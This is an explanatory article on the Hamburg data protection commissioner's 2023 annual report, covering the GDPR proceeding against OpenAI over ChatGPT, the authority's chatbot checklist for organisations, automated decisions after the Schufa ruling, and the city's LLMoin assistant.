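# The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report on ChatGPT and Large Language Models

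## The authority, the report and the law behind it

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (HmbBfDI in German, or "the Hamburg authority") supervises how companies and public bodies in the city-state of Hamburg handle information about people. It mainly enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018. Thomas Fuchs became commissioner in November 2021. On 15 April 2024 he presented the authority's 32nd annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2023* (2024, "the 2023 report"), to Carola Veit, the president of Hamburg's parliament. The report covers the first full year in which ChatGPT was on the market. It describes a proceeding against OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and includes a checklist for organisations that use chatbots and a section on a language-model assistant for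 the city's own staff.

### A state authority with a national role

Germany's sixteen states run most of the country's public administration, and data protection developed the same way. Hesse passed the world's first data protection act in 1970, years before there was a federal one. Under federal law, the states still supervise private companies as well as their own ministries, schools and police forces, while a federal commissioner supervises federal bodies and the telecommunications and postal companies. Every state therefore has its own data protection authority, and Bavaria has two. These authorities meet with the federal commissioner in the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK) to agree on common positions.

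The German state where a company has its seat is responsible for supervising it. Hamburg has unusual weight because Google and Meta both set up their German head offices in the city, which gives its authority the leading role for them within Germany. Both companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, however, so the Irish authority leads on their cross-border processing under the GDPR's one-stop shop. Hamburg takes part in those cases for the German side, sometimes to considerable effect. When the Irish authority drafted its decisions on advertising at Facebook and Instagram, HmbBfDI coordinated and filed objections. In December 2022 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's data protection authorities, then decided that Meta could not base behavioural advertising on its contract with users or on its own legitimate interests. Hamburg also negotiated with Google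 the terms on which Street View could show new pictures of Germany for the first time since 2010, including an early right for residents to object to images of their homes.

The authority had a little over fifty staff, according to its staff list of 1 January 2024. Two of them have artificial intelligence in their job descriptions, one alongside cookie law and strategic planning, the other alongside biometrics and video surveillance. Hamburg had jurisdiction over OpenAI because the company had no establishment in the EU at the time, but Hamburg had no special national role in supervising it.

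### What an annual report is

Article 59 GDPR requires every data protection authority to write a yearly report on its activities, send it to parliament and government, and make it available to the public. Several German authorities therefore produced reports for 2023. LDA Brandenburg's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2023* cites Article 59 as its basis and went to that state's parliament and government. Bremen's commissioner addressed LfDI Bremen's *6. Jahresbericht der Landesbeauftragten für Datenschutz nach der Europäischen Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (2024) to the state parliament and the president of the senate. At federal level, BfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2023*, which like Hamburg's is a 32nd report, went to the president of the Bundestag. Hamburg printed 400 copies of its report, with an AI-generated picture on the cover.

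An annual report is an account of the authority's work and is not legally binding. Companies are bound by the GDPR, court judgments, and the reprimands, orders and fines that an authority can issue under Article 58 GDPR. Each of these measures applies to a particular organisation, which can challenge it in court. A company breaks no rule by ignoring a recommendation in an annual report. If the authority thinks the company has broken the GDPR, it has to open a proceeding and show that it has.

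The 2023 report nonetheless has some practical force. It sets out how the authority interprets the law before any court has tested that interpretation, and organisations in Hamburg can expect the authority to act on it. Fuchs writes in the preface that many companies already base their internal rules on the chatbot checklist. However, the authority is describing its own work and chooses what to include. The editorial deadline was 31 December 2023, so most of the AI matters in the report were unfinished. The AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, was then in the last phase of negotiation. When the report was presented in April 2024, the authority's press release described the Act as recently adopted (HmbBfDI, 2024).

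### The terms of the law

The GDPR applies when someone processes personal data, and it defines both terms more broadly than everyday usage does. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. HmbBfDI treats photographs of an inhabited flat as personal data because the furnishings can reveal who lives there. An employee who asks a chatbot to draft a payment reminder to the only vet in a certain village has therefore entered personal data, even without naming her.

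Processing covers practically everything one can do with personal data, including collecting, storing, disclosing and deleting it. A chatbot provider processes personal data when it copies a web page about a local politician into its training material, and again when the chatbot answers a question about that politician.

Most duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how personal data is processed. If a housing company has its staff use a chatbot to write to tenants, the company is the controller for the tenants' details that staff type in. The chatbot's provider also becomes a controller if it uses those details to train its own models.

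Any processing of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 GDPR: consent, a contract with the person concerned, a legal obligation, the protection of vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interest, which requires weighing an organisation's interest against the rights of the people concerned. A chatbot provider can ask its registered users for consent to train on their conversations, but it can hardly ask everyone whose name appears on the web. Public authorities have even fewer options, because the GDPR does not let them rely on legitimate interest when performing their tasks. The Hamburg authority encountered this limit when advising on a city project in which an AI module was to suggest the right department for each incoming letter. It had little objection to the suggestions, because a member of staff still made the decision. However, it found no general legal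 basis for training the module on real letters, and it advised the city to use synthetic data for the time being.

Article 9 GDPR sets stricter rules for special categories of data. It forbids processing data on health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other matters unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent. A company's legitimate interest alone is not enough. For example, someone who asks a chatbot how to talk to a colleague about the colleague's depression sends the provider health data about a third person.

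People have rights against a controller that processes their data. The right of access lets them find out what data the controller holds on them and obtain a copy. A journalist, for example, could ask a chatbot provider which texts about her it had collected for training. Under the right to correction, a man whom a chatbot wrongly describes as a convicted fraudster can demand that the provider correct the error. The right to deletion applies, among other cases, when the controller no longer needs the data or never had a legal basis for them. A former user might invoke it to have old conversations erased. A controller normally has one month to respond. Many miss this deadline even with ordinary records, and HmbBfDI regularly receives complaints about debt collectors that leave requests for access and deletion unanswered. A debt collector can at least look up a name in a database, but it is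 much less clear what looking up, correcting or deleting data would involve in a language model.

### How a language model works

A large language model (LLM) is a mathematical model that predicts text. Its developers collect a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next in a passage. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, typically billions of them, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After a vast number of these steps, the developers usually train the model further on sample dialogues and people's ratings of its answers, which makes it useful as an assistant. When someone uses the model, it computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and this repeats until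 the answer is complete. The parameters ordinarily stay fixed during a conversation, but the provider may keep the conversation for later training.

In one sentence of its checklist, HmbBfDI describes LLMs as generating text that has a mathematical probability of coming close to the desired result. It adds that they are known for "hallucination", the invention of statements that look right but are false. Personal data can therefore appear in the training text, in what the user types and in the answer. In 2023 the authority raised, but did not answer, the question of whether the trained parameters also contain personal data.

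The checklist still used terminology loosely. It gives ChatGPT, Luminous and Bard as examples of well-known LLMs, but only Luminous, from the German company Aleph Alpha, is the name of a model. ChatGPT and Google's Bard (since renamed Gemini) are services built on models. A service has user accounts and stored conversations, which can hold personal data, and filters, which can block it. How data protection law applies is a harder question for the model itself, which consists of parameters.

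### Where language models appear in the report

The 2023 report has 216 numbered pages in eight chapters, and at most fourteen of those pages deal with language models. The introduction (pages 12 to 15) discusses the difficulty of explaining the output of a system whose workings nobody can trace in the individual case, and then presents an argument about who should supervise AI. The fifteen-point checklist fills pages 86 to 90. The account of the ChatGPT proceeding (pages 156 to 158) is in the chapter on cross-border matters rather than the one on fines, orders and court cases, because the authority was still questioning OpenAI when the year ended. LLMoin, the city's assistant, has a short section on pages 173 and 174, among the projects on which the authority advised public bodies.

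The authority also dealt with other kinds of AI in 2023. From July to October the Hamburg police tested software that detects movements such as kicks, blows and falls, using four cameras at the Hansaplatz, a square near the main station. The authority raised no fundamental objection, but noted that in many instances the police could not tell why the software had sounded an alarm, which in its view considerably weakened the evaluation of the trial. In another case a journalist reported that a logistics company was using AI to analyse the emotions of callers and call-centre staff. The company showed that it had never used the software in that way. The case left the authority with a catalogue of questions on emotion and speech analysis, and the authority expects more such cases.

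### The figures for 2023

HmbBfDI counted 3,215 written submissions in 2023, of which 2,537 were complaints about data protection. The comparison with the year before looks like this:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 2,160 | 2,537 |
| Written advice | 361 | 329 |
| Advice by telephone | 1,432 | 1,130 |
| Notified data breaches | 859 | 925 |
| Hacking attacks among the breaches | 227 | 235 |
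| Cross-border cases in the EU's case system | 16 | 38 |

Complaints rose by about 17 percent, to the third-highest level since the GDPR began to apply. The authority attributes the increase largely to the products of Meta and Google. Hamburg was the lead authority in 11 of the 38 cross-border cases. In the other 27 it was a concerned authority, meaning that the processing affected its residents.

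The authority took few formal measures by comparison. It issued 26 reprimands, 2 orders and 8 fines, but no warnings, which the GDPR reserves for processing that has not yet begun. The number of fines varies considerably from year to year: heise online's *Data protection* (2024) reports 15 for 2022 and 14 for 2024 up to July, the latter totalling 130,000 euros. Dividing the 36 measures by the 2,537 complaints would not give an enforcement rate, because some investigations start without a complaint, complaints about Meta generally go on to the Irish authority, and many cases end when the company changes its practices. Most of the website operators whom Hamburg examined over their cookies in 2023, for instance, cooperated and adapted their sites. Fuchs defends this approach in the preface, where he calls fines often necessary but no substitute for dialogue aimed at results. It is less clear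 how well dialogue works with a company on another continent.

The authority's statistics do not show how many people complained about ChatGPT, because they do not break complaints down by company or service. The section on the ChatGPT proceeding gives no number either, nor do the three other places indexed under ChatGPT (the introduction, the checklist and the section on LLMoin). HmbBfDI records that it opened the proceeding against OpenAI in coordination with several other German state authorities. Its section on the proceeding does not mention a complaint as the trigger, and nothing in the statistics or the indexed passages supports the idea that a wave of complaints in Hamburg led to the case.

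## The proceeding against OpenAI over ChatGPT

For its proceeding against OpenAI, HmbBfDI needed jurisdiction over the US company and an explanation of how it had built ChatGPT. At the end of 2023, HmbBfDI had jurisdiction but was still asking OpenAI to explain how it had built the system.

### Who could act against OpenAI

The GDPR covers companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people inside it, but only a company with an establishment in the EU gets a lead authority under the one-stop shop. OpenAI had no such establishment, so HmbBfDI considered every European authority with affected residents competent. In Germany this meant all the state authorities, as Schleswig-Holstein's commissioner told a summer school in Oslo that August (Hansen, 2023, *AI and Data Protection*).

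Hamburg's account does not mention OpenAI Ireland, a subsidiary that OpenAI founded on 24 March 2023, according to the company's submissions to the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the court in Rome that later ruled on Italy's fine against OpenAI. Registering a subsidiary does not by itself create an establishment, which must carry out real activity through stable arrangements. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's establishment only on 15 February 2024. The Rome court used that date, and on that basis HmbBfDI was right that OpenAI had no establishment in 2023.

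Suppose ChatGPT falsely tells users that a teacher in Hamburg lost her last job for stealing. In autumn 2023 she asks OpenAI for a correction, gets no useful reply and complains to HmbBfDI. The authority can itself question OpenAI, decide whether the company has broken the GDPR, and order a correction or impose a fine. If ChatGPT tells a similar story about a teacher in Lyon, the French authority handles that complaint and may reach the opposite conclusion about the same model.

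A year later the Hamburg teacher can still complain to HmbBfDI in German. HmbBfDI now passes her complaint to the Irish authority, which investigates and drafts the decision, and keeps her informed. Hamburg then has four weeks to object. If Ireland does not accept the objection, the EDPB decides, as it did on Meta's advertising in 2022. The Irish authority issues the final decision unless the complaint is rejected, in which case HmbBfDI issues it so that the teacher can challenge it in a Hamburg court rather than in Dublin. HmbBfDI can no longer order OpenAI to do anything on its own, but it presents the one-stop shop as better protection for consumers because they can always turn to their local authority.

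There are a few exceptions. A local authority may handle a case that substantially affects people only in its own country. The teacher's complaint may not qualify, because the false statement about her was caused by a model that OpenAI offers across Europe. Even if it did, the Irish authority could take the case over. A local authority can also act if the lead authority declines to. In urgent cases it can issue an order for its own territory for up to three months. Norway's authority did this to Meta in July 2023, and in October the EDPB followed with a ban on using personal data for advertising without consent.

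### The legal test

HmbBfDI holds that, for practical reasons alone, only legitimate interest can justify the processing of personal data in OpenAI's models. This is convincing for text from the web, but less so for the conversations of ChatGPT's registered users, because OpenAI could ask them for consent. HmbBfDI asked OpenAI about both kinds of data but does not distinguish between them when it discusses the legal basis.

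The authority treats any interest that the law does not forbid as legitimate, so it assumes that OpenAI has one. The outcome therefore depends on whether the rights of the people concerned outweigh that interest, and the authority considers OpenAI's protective measures decisive in weighing the two. Under this approach, the same web page could be lawful training material for a company that filters its data well and unlawful for one that does not.

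HmbBfDI leaves out the necessity test in Article 6(1)(f) GDPR, which permits only processing that is necessary for the legitimate interest. The EU's Court of Justice treated necessity as a separate condition in its judgment of 4 July 2023 against Meta, which HmbBfDI discusses in the next section of its report. Processing fails this condition if the controller could reasonably achieve its purpose just as effectively by less intrusive means.

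A model can learn how German news prose works about equally well from a local newspaper story about a burglary if the developer first replaces the victim's name with an invented one. But if the model is meant to answer questions about the federal chancellor, the developer can hardly leave out the chancellor's name. Using real names might therefore be necessary for public figures but not for private individuals. OpenAI could reply that nobody can reliably separate the two in billions of pages, and that a method which makes the model worse is not equally effective. That dispute is partly an empirical one about how well filters work. HmbBfDI asked about filters, but only to weigh interests.

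When a company relies on legitimate interest, people also have a right to object under Article 21 GDPR. Hansen questioned whether people could opt out this way in practice. The teacher would first have to know that OpenAI had collected a text about her. If she objected after training, the company could delete the text from its collection, but it was unclear in 2023 what it could do about the model. Hansen listed "unlearning", which means removing the influence of particular training data from a finished model, as a topic for research.

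Special categories of data cause a more serious problem for HmbBfDI's test. Processing them requires an exception under Article 9 GDPR, however good the safeguards are. The authority mentions them among its questions about technical and organisational measures, which makes them look like one more factor to weigh. Explicit consent is not an option for text from the web. The other obvious exception, for data that the person has manifestly made public, would cover a politician's party membership on her own website but not a patient's diagnosis that a relative has posted in a forum, and a program that collects web pages cannot easily distinguish the two.

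Under the Meta judgment, if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them at collection, the prohibition applies to the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item that no exception covers. Applied literally to text from the web, this rule would make practically every large training set unlawful, however carefully the developer filtered it afterwards. The case concerned a social network's data on its users, however, and whether the court's reasoning applies to language models is debatable. HmbBfDI does not address this question, although its conclusion that OpenAI's safeguards decide the case depends on the answer.

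### What the German authorities asked

HmbBfDI writes that it questioned OpenAI repeatedly, in coordination with the other authorities involved. The questions covered the collection of training data, measures to protect sensitive data, later rounds of training, filters, the use of data from conversations, and how people can exercise their rights. The report does not give the dates or wording of the questions.

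More is known about the other states. In April 2023 Thuringia's authority said that the DSK was coordinating the examination of ChatGPT (TLfDI, 2023). Schleswig-Holstein published the questionnaire on 19 April, and DataGuidance's *Schleswig-Holstein* names Hesse and Rhineland-Palatinate among the authorities that sent it. Dieter Kugelmann, the commissioner of Rhineland-Palatinate and head of the DSK's AI taskforce, wrote to OpenAI on 20 April, according to LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz 2023* (2024). The authorities wanted answers by 11 June, Hansen said at the time in The Journal's *Germany launches data protection inquiry over ChatGPT*.

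OpenAI answered at the end of June. LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz calls the answers cooperative and extensive, but they left enough open for the authorities to send a second set of questions in October. Rhineland-Palatinate's had 79 questions, according to IAPP's *German state DPA issues questionnaire to OpenAI* (2023). This round concentrated on special categories of data and on access, correction and deletion. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Rheinland-Palatinate DPA second request to OpenAI on ChatGPT's personal data processing*, the authorities also asked whether OpenAI could recognise personal data as such during training and use. OpenAI would need to do so in order to filter, correct or delete that data.

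Hansen listed the topics of the German catalogue in her talk. A liberal member of Hesse's parliament, Stirböck (2024), in *ChatGPT und Datenschutz*, gave almost the same list for the letters that Hesse's commissioner had sent in April and October. A comparison with Hamburg's account looks like this:

| Topic | Hamburg's account | Topics in Hansen and Stirböck |
|---|---|---|
| Rights of the people concerned | yes | yes |
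| Collection of training data | yes | no separate heading |
| Later training and filters | yes | no separate heading |
| Data protection impact assessment | no | yes |
| Protection of children | no | yes |
| Transfers out of the EU | no | yes |
| Use by other services or companies | no | yes |

The differences may be smaller than they look. HmbBfDI gives only examples of its questions, and the other states' broad headings, such as the lawfulness of processing, could cover questions about training data and filters. Because the authorities coordinated, Hamburg's letters probably overlapped heavily with the rest, though there is no good evidence that they were identical.

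No German authority appears to have published OpenAI's answers. In June 2024, Stirböck asked Hesse's government how it assessed them. The interior minister, Roman Poseck, replied that only the state's independent commissioner could supervise companies and that the government had no power to examine anything. The best available substitute is what OpenAI told the Italian authority, which Chiara (2025) summarises. OpenAI said its training data came from publicly available text on the internet, data licensed from other companies, and data from users and trainers. It said it left out websites with large amounts of personal data, avoided the dark web, used Microsoft software to remove personal information, and told outside contractors to keep personal data out of the fine-tuning material.

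HmbBfDI was asking about measures like these, and they would count in OpenAI's favour when the authority weighed the interests. They also make it harder to argue that using the personal data was necessary, because a company that removes personal information from some of its training text has to explain why it needed to keep the rest. To judge how well any of the measures works, an authority would need more than a list of them. It would need error rates, or access to samples of the data before and after filtering.

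### The European taskforce

In 2023, the EDPB set up a ChatGPT taskforce through which Hamburg and the other authorities coordinated their investigations. The EDPB published a report on the taskforce's work on 24 May 2024. PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) points out that the report contains preliminary views and does not prejudge any national investigation.

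Like HmbBfDI, the taskforce began its analysis of the legal basis with legitimate interest, which OpenAI relied on both for collecting web text and for training on what users typed or uploaded. Unlike HmbBfDI, the taskforce included necessity in the test, according to *AI, ChatGPT And The EDPB* (2024) by the Irish law firm William Fry. Ashurst's *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report* adds that the taskforce wanted authorities to consider the company's safeguards and what people could reasonably expect to happen to their data. The teacher might expect a search engine to find her name on her school's website, but it is much less certain that she should also expect a company to train a chatbot on it, particularly if the page is older than ChatGPT.

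GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* describes the safeguards the taskforce named, which include measures to delete or anonymise personal data from the web before training starts. This is more specific than anything in Hamburg's account. If developers could do it thoroughly, most of the dispute about training would disappear, along with much of the information a chatbot can give about people.

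The taskforce also said that providers should tell users explicitly that generated text may be biased or made up. But it considered such notices "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). That headline goes further than the taskforce could, because only an authority with jurisdiction can establish that OpenAI has broken the law.

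The taskforce also observed that OpenAI steered people towards deletion where correction was not technically feasible. The Hamburg teacher might therefore be able to have information about her removed from ChatGPT's answers, but not corrected. That may be enough for her, but a self-employed architect who wants clients to find her would be worse off if ChatGPT's answers left her out. The GDPR gives her a right to correction as well as to deletion.

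### From Hamburg to Dublin

HmbBfDI reported no finding or sanction against OpenAI for 2023. It expected the company to set up an establishment in an EU country, after which Hamburg would stay involved as a concerned authority. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI Ireland two months before Fuchs presented the report, so the passage on jurisdiction was already out of date.

Italy was the only country to fine OpenAI over ChatGPT. In March 2023 its data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing the data of people in Italy, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI 15 million euros, partly because the company had not shown that it had identified a legal basis before it began training. A court of first instance, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the case should have gone to Ireland. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken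 the GDPR.

The judgment is directly relevant to what Hamburg could do with its own proceeding. In November 2023, the German law firm Loschelder argued in *Datenschutzbehörden nehmen ChatGPT gründlich unter die Lupe* that a move to Ireland would not end the German examination, because the examination also concerned what OpenAI had done in the past. The Italian authority defended its fine similarly, claiming that it remained responsible for infringements completed before February 2024. It sent Ireland only its files on continuing infringements.

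The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma rejected this distinction. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which any pending case passes to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made its final decision. The court saw two practical advantages in this rule. The date of a decision is easy to establish, whereas the authorities could argue at length about whether an infringement is complete or continuing. A court can also settle jurisdiction without first deciding what the company did wrong. Loschelder was therefore right that the examination would not end, but on the court's reading it continues in Dublin, with the German authorities taking part.

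An Italian court cannot bind HmbBfDI, and the EDPB's opinion is guidance rather than law. But the opinion was addressed to all European authorities, and under it Hamburg had little scope to finish the case alone after February 2024. The court noted that other authorities, which it did not name, had handed their files on OpenAI to Ireland. Hamburg may well have been among them, but neither a transfer nor a final decision by HmbBfDI appears to be public. There is only weak evidence from Hesse, where HBDI's *Vierundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz*, which covers 2025, has a chapter on a proceeding against the Chinese company DeepSeek but none devoted to OpenAI.

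The Irish authority has thus been responsible for OpenAI's cross-border processing since February 2024, and holds at least some of the other authorities' files. It had not issued a final decision on ChatGPT by March 2026, when Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described the annulled Italian fine as the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe. None appears to have followed since. The GDPR requires a lead authority to submit its draft decision to the others without delay, but sets no deadline for the investigation that precedes it. HmbBfDI cannot formally object until the Irish authority submits a draft, and to take any measure of its own against ChatGPT, it would have to show that one of the narrow exceptions applies.

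## The rules for organisations that use chatbots, and who should supervise them

HmbBfDI published its *Checklist for the use of LLM-based chatbots* (2023) for organisations already using ChatGPT while its proceeding against OpenAI was still open. The checklist came out on 13 November 2023, about a month after the German authorities had sent OpenAI their second set of questions. HmbBfDI calls it the first such guide from a data protection authority and expected the DSK to draw on it for a joint one. In the last of the fifteen points, HmbBfDI warns that the authorities were still examining whether the language models on the market were lawful, so a company that followed the whole checklist could still be using an unlawful model.

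### The fifteen points

| Risk | Points | What the authority recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled use | 1, 2, 13, 14, 15 | Written rules with examples, early involvement of the data protection officer, staff training, attention to copyright and trade secrets, regular review |
| Accounts and access | 3, 4, 9 | Work accounts without employees' names, strong passwords plus a further login factor, no chat history |
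| Personal data going in | 5, 7 | No personal data if the provider may use it for its own purposes, and caution with details that identify someone indirectly |
| Personal data coming out | 6 | Only prompts that do not relate to individuals |
| Reuse for training | 8 | An opt-out, if necessary through a different contract |
| False or discriminatory output | 10, 11 | Checks by the user before any further use |
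| Decisions about people | 12 | A human decision-maker with real discretion |

The advice on accounts protects employees as well as customers. If a clerk registers with a private email address and phone number, the provider can link everything the clerk types at work to one person. HmbBfDI therefore recommends accounts that belong to the organisation, with dedicated email addresses. But colleagues who share an account can read each other's conversations, as can an attacker who obtains the password, so the authority also advises switching off the history. Without names or a history, a company would struggle to find out later who entered a customer's file into the chatbot, a drawback the checklist does not mention.

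The authority tells users to choose their questions carefully to keep personal data out of the answers. It accepts a request for an advertising text for a product, but objects to asking which people are likely to be interested in the product. It also warns that if a provider trains a chatbot on what users type in, strangers could obtain that information by asking the chatbot. How far this is possible depends on how much of its training data the model retains.

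The checklist's example of discrimination is a chatbot that recommends favouring male spectacle wearers for a vacancy. The answer names nobody, but an employer who followed it would be selecting applicants by sex and eyesight. HmbBfDI makes the user responsible for noticing this, which works when the bias is so blatant. A subtler bias may only become visible when someone compares hundreds of answers, and the checklist contains no advice on testing for it.

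### A reference letter for a car salesman

German employers must give departing staff a written reference on request, and its stock phrases correspond to school grades. The Hamburg commissioner uses such a reference to explain how a prompt can identify someone indirectly. In the example, a user asks a chatbot to draft a reference "in the satisfactory range" for a salesman at car dealership X.

Suppose the dealership has three salesmen, one of whom leaves at the end of June. On 25 June the office manager types the request into the company's chatbot account. The provider now has the dealership's name, the man's occupation, the date and an assessment of his work as mediocre. Anyone who knows who left the dealership that summer can identify him. The manager never typed his name, so there is no name to delete. Leaving out the dealership's name would not help much either, because the account is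 registered to the dealership and the provider can see when the request came in.

The manager could instead ask for sample references for a car salesman in each of the usual grades, pick one, and add the name and dates in a word processor. The provider would learn that the dealership was probably writing a reference, but not what it thought of the salesman. The manager would still have to read the draft closely, in case the chatbot had made something up, such as that he had trained apprentices.

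The 2023 report gives two answers to whether she could enter his name if the dealership had a better contract with the provider. In the introduction, HmbBfDI writes that, according to its checklist, personal data can be neither entered nor output with legal certainty. The checklist itself is less strict. Point 5 rules out entering personal data if the provider's terms allow it to use the data for its own purposes. Under Point 6, in the German version printed in the report, users should avoid personal data in the output as far as possible. The English version omits that qualification. The headings of both points are absolute, however, which may explain the sentence in the introduction.

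The conditional rule makes more legal sense. A provider that handles data only on its customer's instructions is a processor under Article 28 GDPR. The dealership then needs a legal basis for writing the reference, which it has, but not for any training by the provider. A company that read the stricter sentence as a ban would give up uses that point 5 permits, and HmbBfDI itself later accepted personal data in the city's own chatbot. The stricter sentence is defensible as a comment on how uncertain the law was while the authorities were still examining the models.

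### When a suggestion becomes a decision

If the manager also let the chatbot work out the grade from the salesman's sales figures, she would be handing over part of a decision about him. Article 22 GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. European law has had a similar rule for almost thirty years, but a company could argue that it did not apply if an employee signed off the result.

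The EU's Court of Justice made that argument much harder to make on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. Schufa, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will pay their debts. It argued that the banks, not Schufa, made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to conclude, carry out or end a contract. On the same day, HmbBfDI published its view of what the judgment meant for AI, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

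HmbBfDI applies the ruling wherever an algorithm effectively decides and human approval is a formality, including in recruitment. This is somewhat narrower than the court's wording, which would also cover a loan officer who reads every file carefully but still draws strongly on the score.

Point 12 of the checklist, written a few weeks before the judgment, already required that staff who approve a chatbot's suggestions have real discretion. It lists lack of time, lack of resources and the opacity of the model as reasons why they might not. For example, a housing company might have a chatbot rank sixty applicants for a flat, and a clerk with only three minutes to spare might invite the top five. She would formally have made the decision, but the software would in effect have rejected the other fifty-five.

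What the clerk would have to do differently is less clear. In the introduction to the 2023 report, HmbBfDI requires the reviewer to understand the automated process well enough to recognise a random error or discrimination and override it. It then concedes that nobody can trace the cause of an individual result from a black box. Taken literally, the two statements would mean that no employee could validly approve a language model's suggestion about a person. A more workable reading is that the clerk must be able to judge the applications herself from the documents and treat the ranking as a second opinion. An authority could check this by looking at how much time clerks spend on each file and how often they depart from the ranking.

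People can also ask for an explanation of the logic behind an automated decision. HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025* (2026) describes a fine in the middle six figures against a financial company for failing, in several cases, to tell applicants enough about how its algorithm decided on their credit card applications. A company that uses a scoring formula can at least list its criteria. For language models, the 2023 report suggests explaining openly what is and isn't known about how they work, but this would give a rejected applicant little to contest.

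### LLMoin

In mid-2023, the city's own administration drew up instructions for staff on ChatGPT, and HmbBfDI had it add advice on keeping personal data out of prompts. The Senate Chancellery, the head office of the city government, then tested an assistant called LLMoin, which ran on Aleph Alpha's Luminous. It could summarise texts, generate texts, help with research and answer free prompts.

HmbBfDI welcomed the fact that the pilot used no personal data, either in prompts or in records of who used the system. It also noted that Luminous was already fully trained, so the city did not have to process personal data for training. This did not settle whether Aleph Alpha had trained the model lawfully.

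The restrictions made the pilot safer but less useful. A clerk could have LLMoin shorten a policy paper, but not a complaint from a resident. According to HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2024* (2025), the city replaced LLMoin's German model in 2024 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that Microsoft runs in its European cloud, and lifted the ban on personal data for data with "normal" protection needs. A year earlier, HmbBfDI had been questioning OpenAI's training methods.

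HmbBfDI has since proposed a scheme for the city in which "normal" covers data whose misuse would do slight harm at most. A letter about a broken street lamp would usually be "normal", but an application for housing benefit would be "high" because it includes details of income. The city enforces this boundary through binding instructions and training, and nothing in the authority's account suggests that the software would stop a clerk from entering more sensitive data.

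At the end of 2024 several matters were still in dispute. The Chancellery had not yet submitted its processing contract with Microsoft or installed the filters it had promised. HmbBfDI considered a data protection impact assessment necessary, but the Chancellery disagreed. HmbBfDI was most critical of a plan to log usage centrally, because the Chancellery could then have tracked how staff in other departments used the system.

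HmbBfDI completed its review in October 2025 without fundamental objections. The Chancellery now stores prompts and answers only after a technical error or with the user's consent. The instructions exclude special categories of data, data on criminal convictions and data on minors. A denylist and a mechanism that sorts requests by purpose allow the city to act on objections, corrections and deletions within the system, but not within the model. HmbBfDI found these measures sufficient because LLMoin is an internal tool with a limited group of users. Its conclusion therefore does not extend to public chatbots. It still criticised the system prompt (the standing instructions sent to the model with every request) and the information given to residents, and understood that the Chancellery was working on both. Authorities in other states that want to use LLMoin can rely on the review.

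In November 2025, HmbBfDI began using LLMoin itself. It had received more than 4,200 complaints that year, over sixty percent more than in 2024, and could hire only a limited number of additional staff. Its employees may use the assistant for summaries, translations and drafts, but not to make or suggest decisions. For now, they also may not enter personal data, in line with the cautious rule of 2023, because the authority wants to complete an impact assessment before it lets them use LLMoin on complaints.

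### Training on the city's letters

LLMoin arrived fully trained, whereas the city's mail-sorting module had to learn from examples. HmbBfDI had accepted the module's suggestions because staff still chose the department. Since the Schufa ruling, that reason is no longer enough on its own, because staff might follow every suggestion. The suggestions are still acceptable, however, because the choice of department does not normally have a legal or similarly significant effect on the sender.

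Public bodies cannot rely on legitimate interest, and HmbBfDI considers the general clause in Hamburg's data protection act suitable only for minor intrusions, so training still lacked a legal basis. Hamburg created one with section 13 of its administrative digitalisation act of 19 November 2024. The section allows public bodies to use AI in their administrative work and to train it, even on data they collected for another purpose. They must use anonymised data if they can. If that would defeat the purpose of the training or take disproportionate effort, they may use pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, for example. If pseudonymised data would cause the same problems, they may use the original data.

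A mail-sorting module could probably learn a lot from letters without names, because the same office handles a dog licence whoever owns the dog. But removing every identifying detail from thousands of letters is laborious. If the city judged the effort disproportionate, it could train on the originals under section 13, although the authority had previously recommended synthetic data.

HmbBfDI prefers this law to the general clauses on which many other states have to base their AI projects. However, it seriously criticises Section 13, which does not specify which categories of data public bodies may use for which kinds of training, or what safeguards they must adopt. The authority had proposed limits on purposes and storage periods, protection against unauthorised access, and rules on people's rights. Under Article 6(3) GDPR, such a law must be proportionate to its aim, and HmbBfDI cannot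 find the necessary weighing of interests in the text. This matters particularly for letters because residents write to public offices about illnesses, and health data also needs an exception under Article 9. If a court agreed with the authority, the city would have trained its system without a valid legal basis.

Hamburg's parliament adopted a separate clause on training software with police data in January 2025. The police used it for the video software at the Hansaplatz, which had produced too many false alarms. HmbBfDI reports that they handed the first recordings to the Fraunhofer institute that develops the software on 8 January 2026.

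### Who should supervise AI

The AI Act adds a second set of rules for systems like these. It bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, for example in education and policing. Each member state must appoint market surveillance authorities to enforce it. When Fuchs presented the 2023 report, he said that the data protection authorities were the only bodies that could be considered for supervising the use of AI systems.

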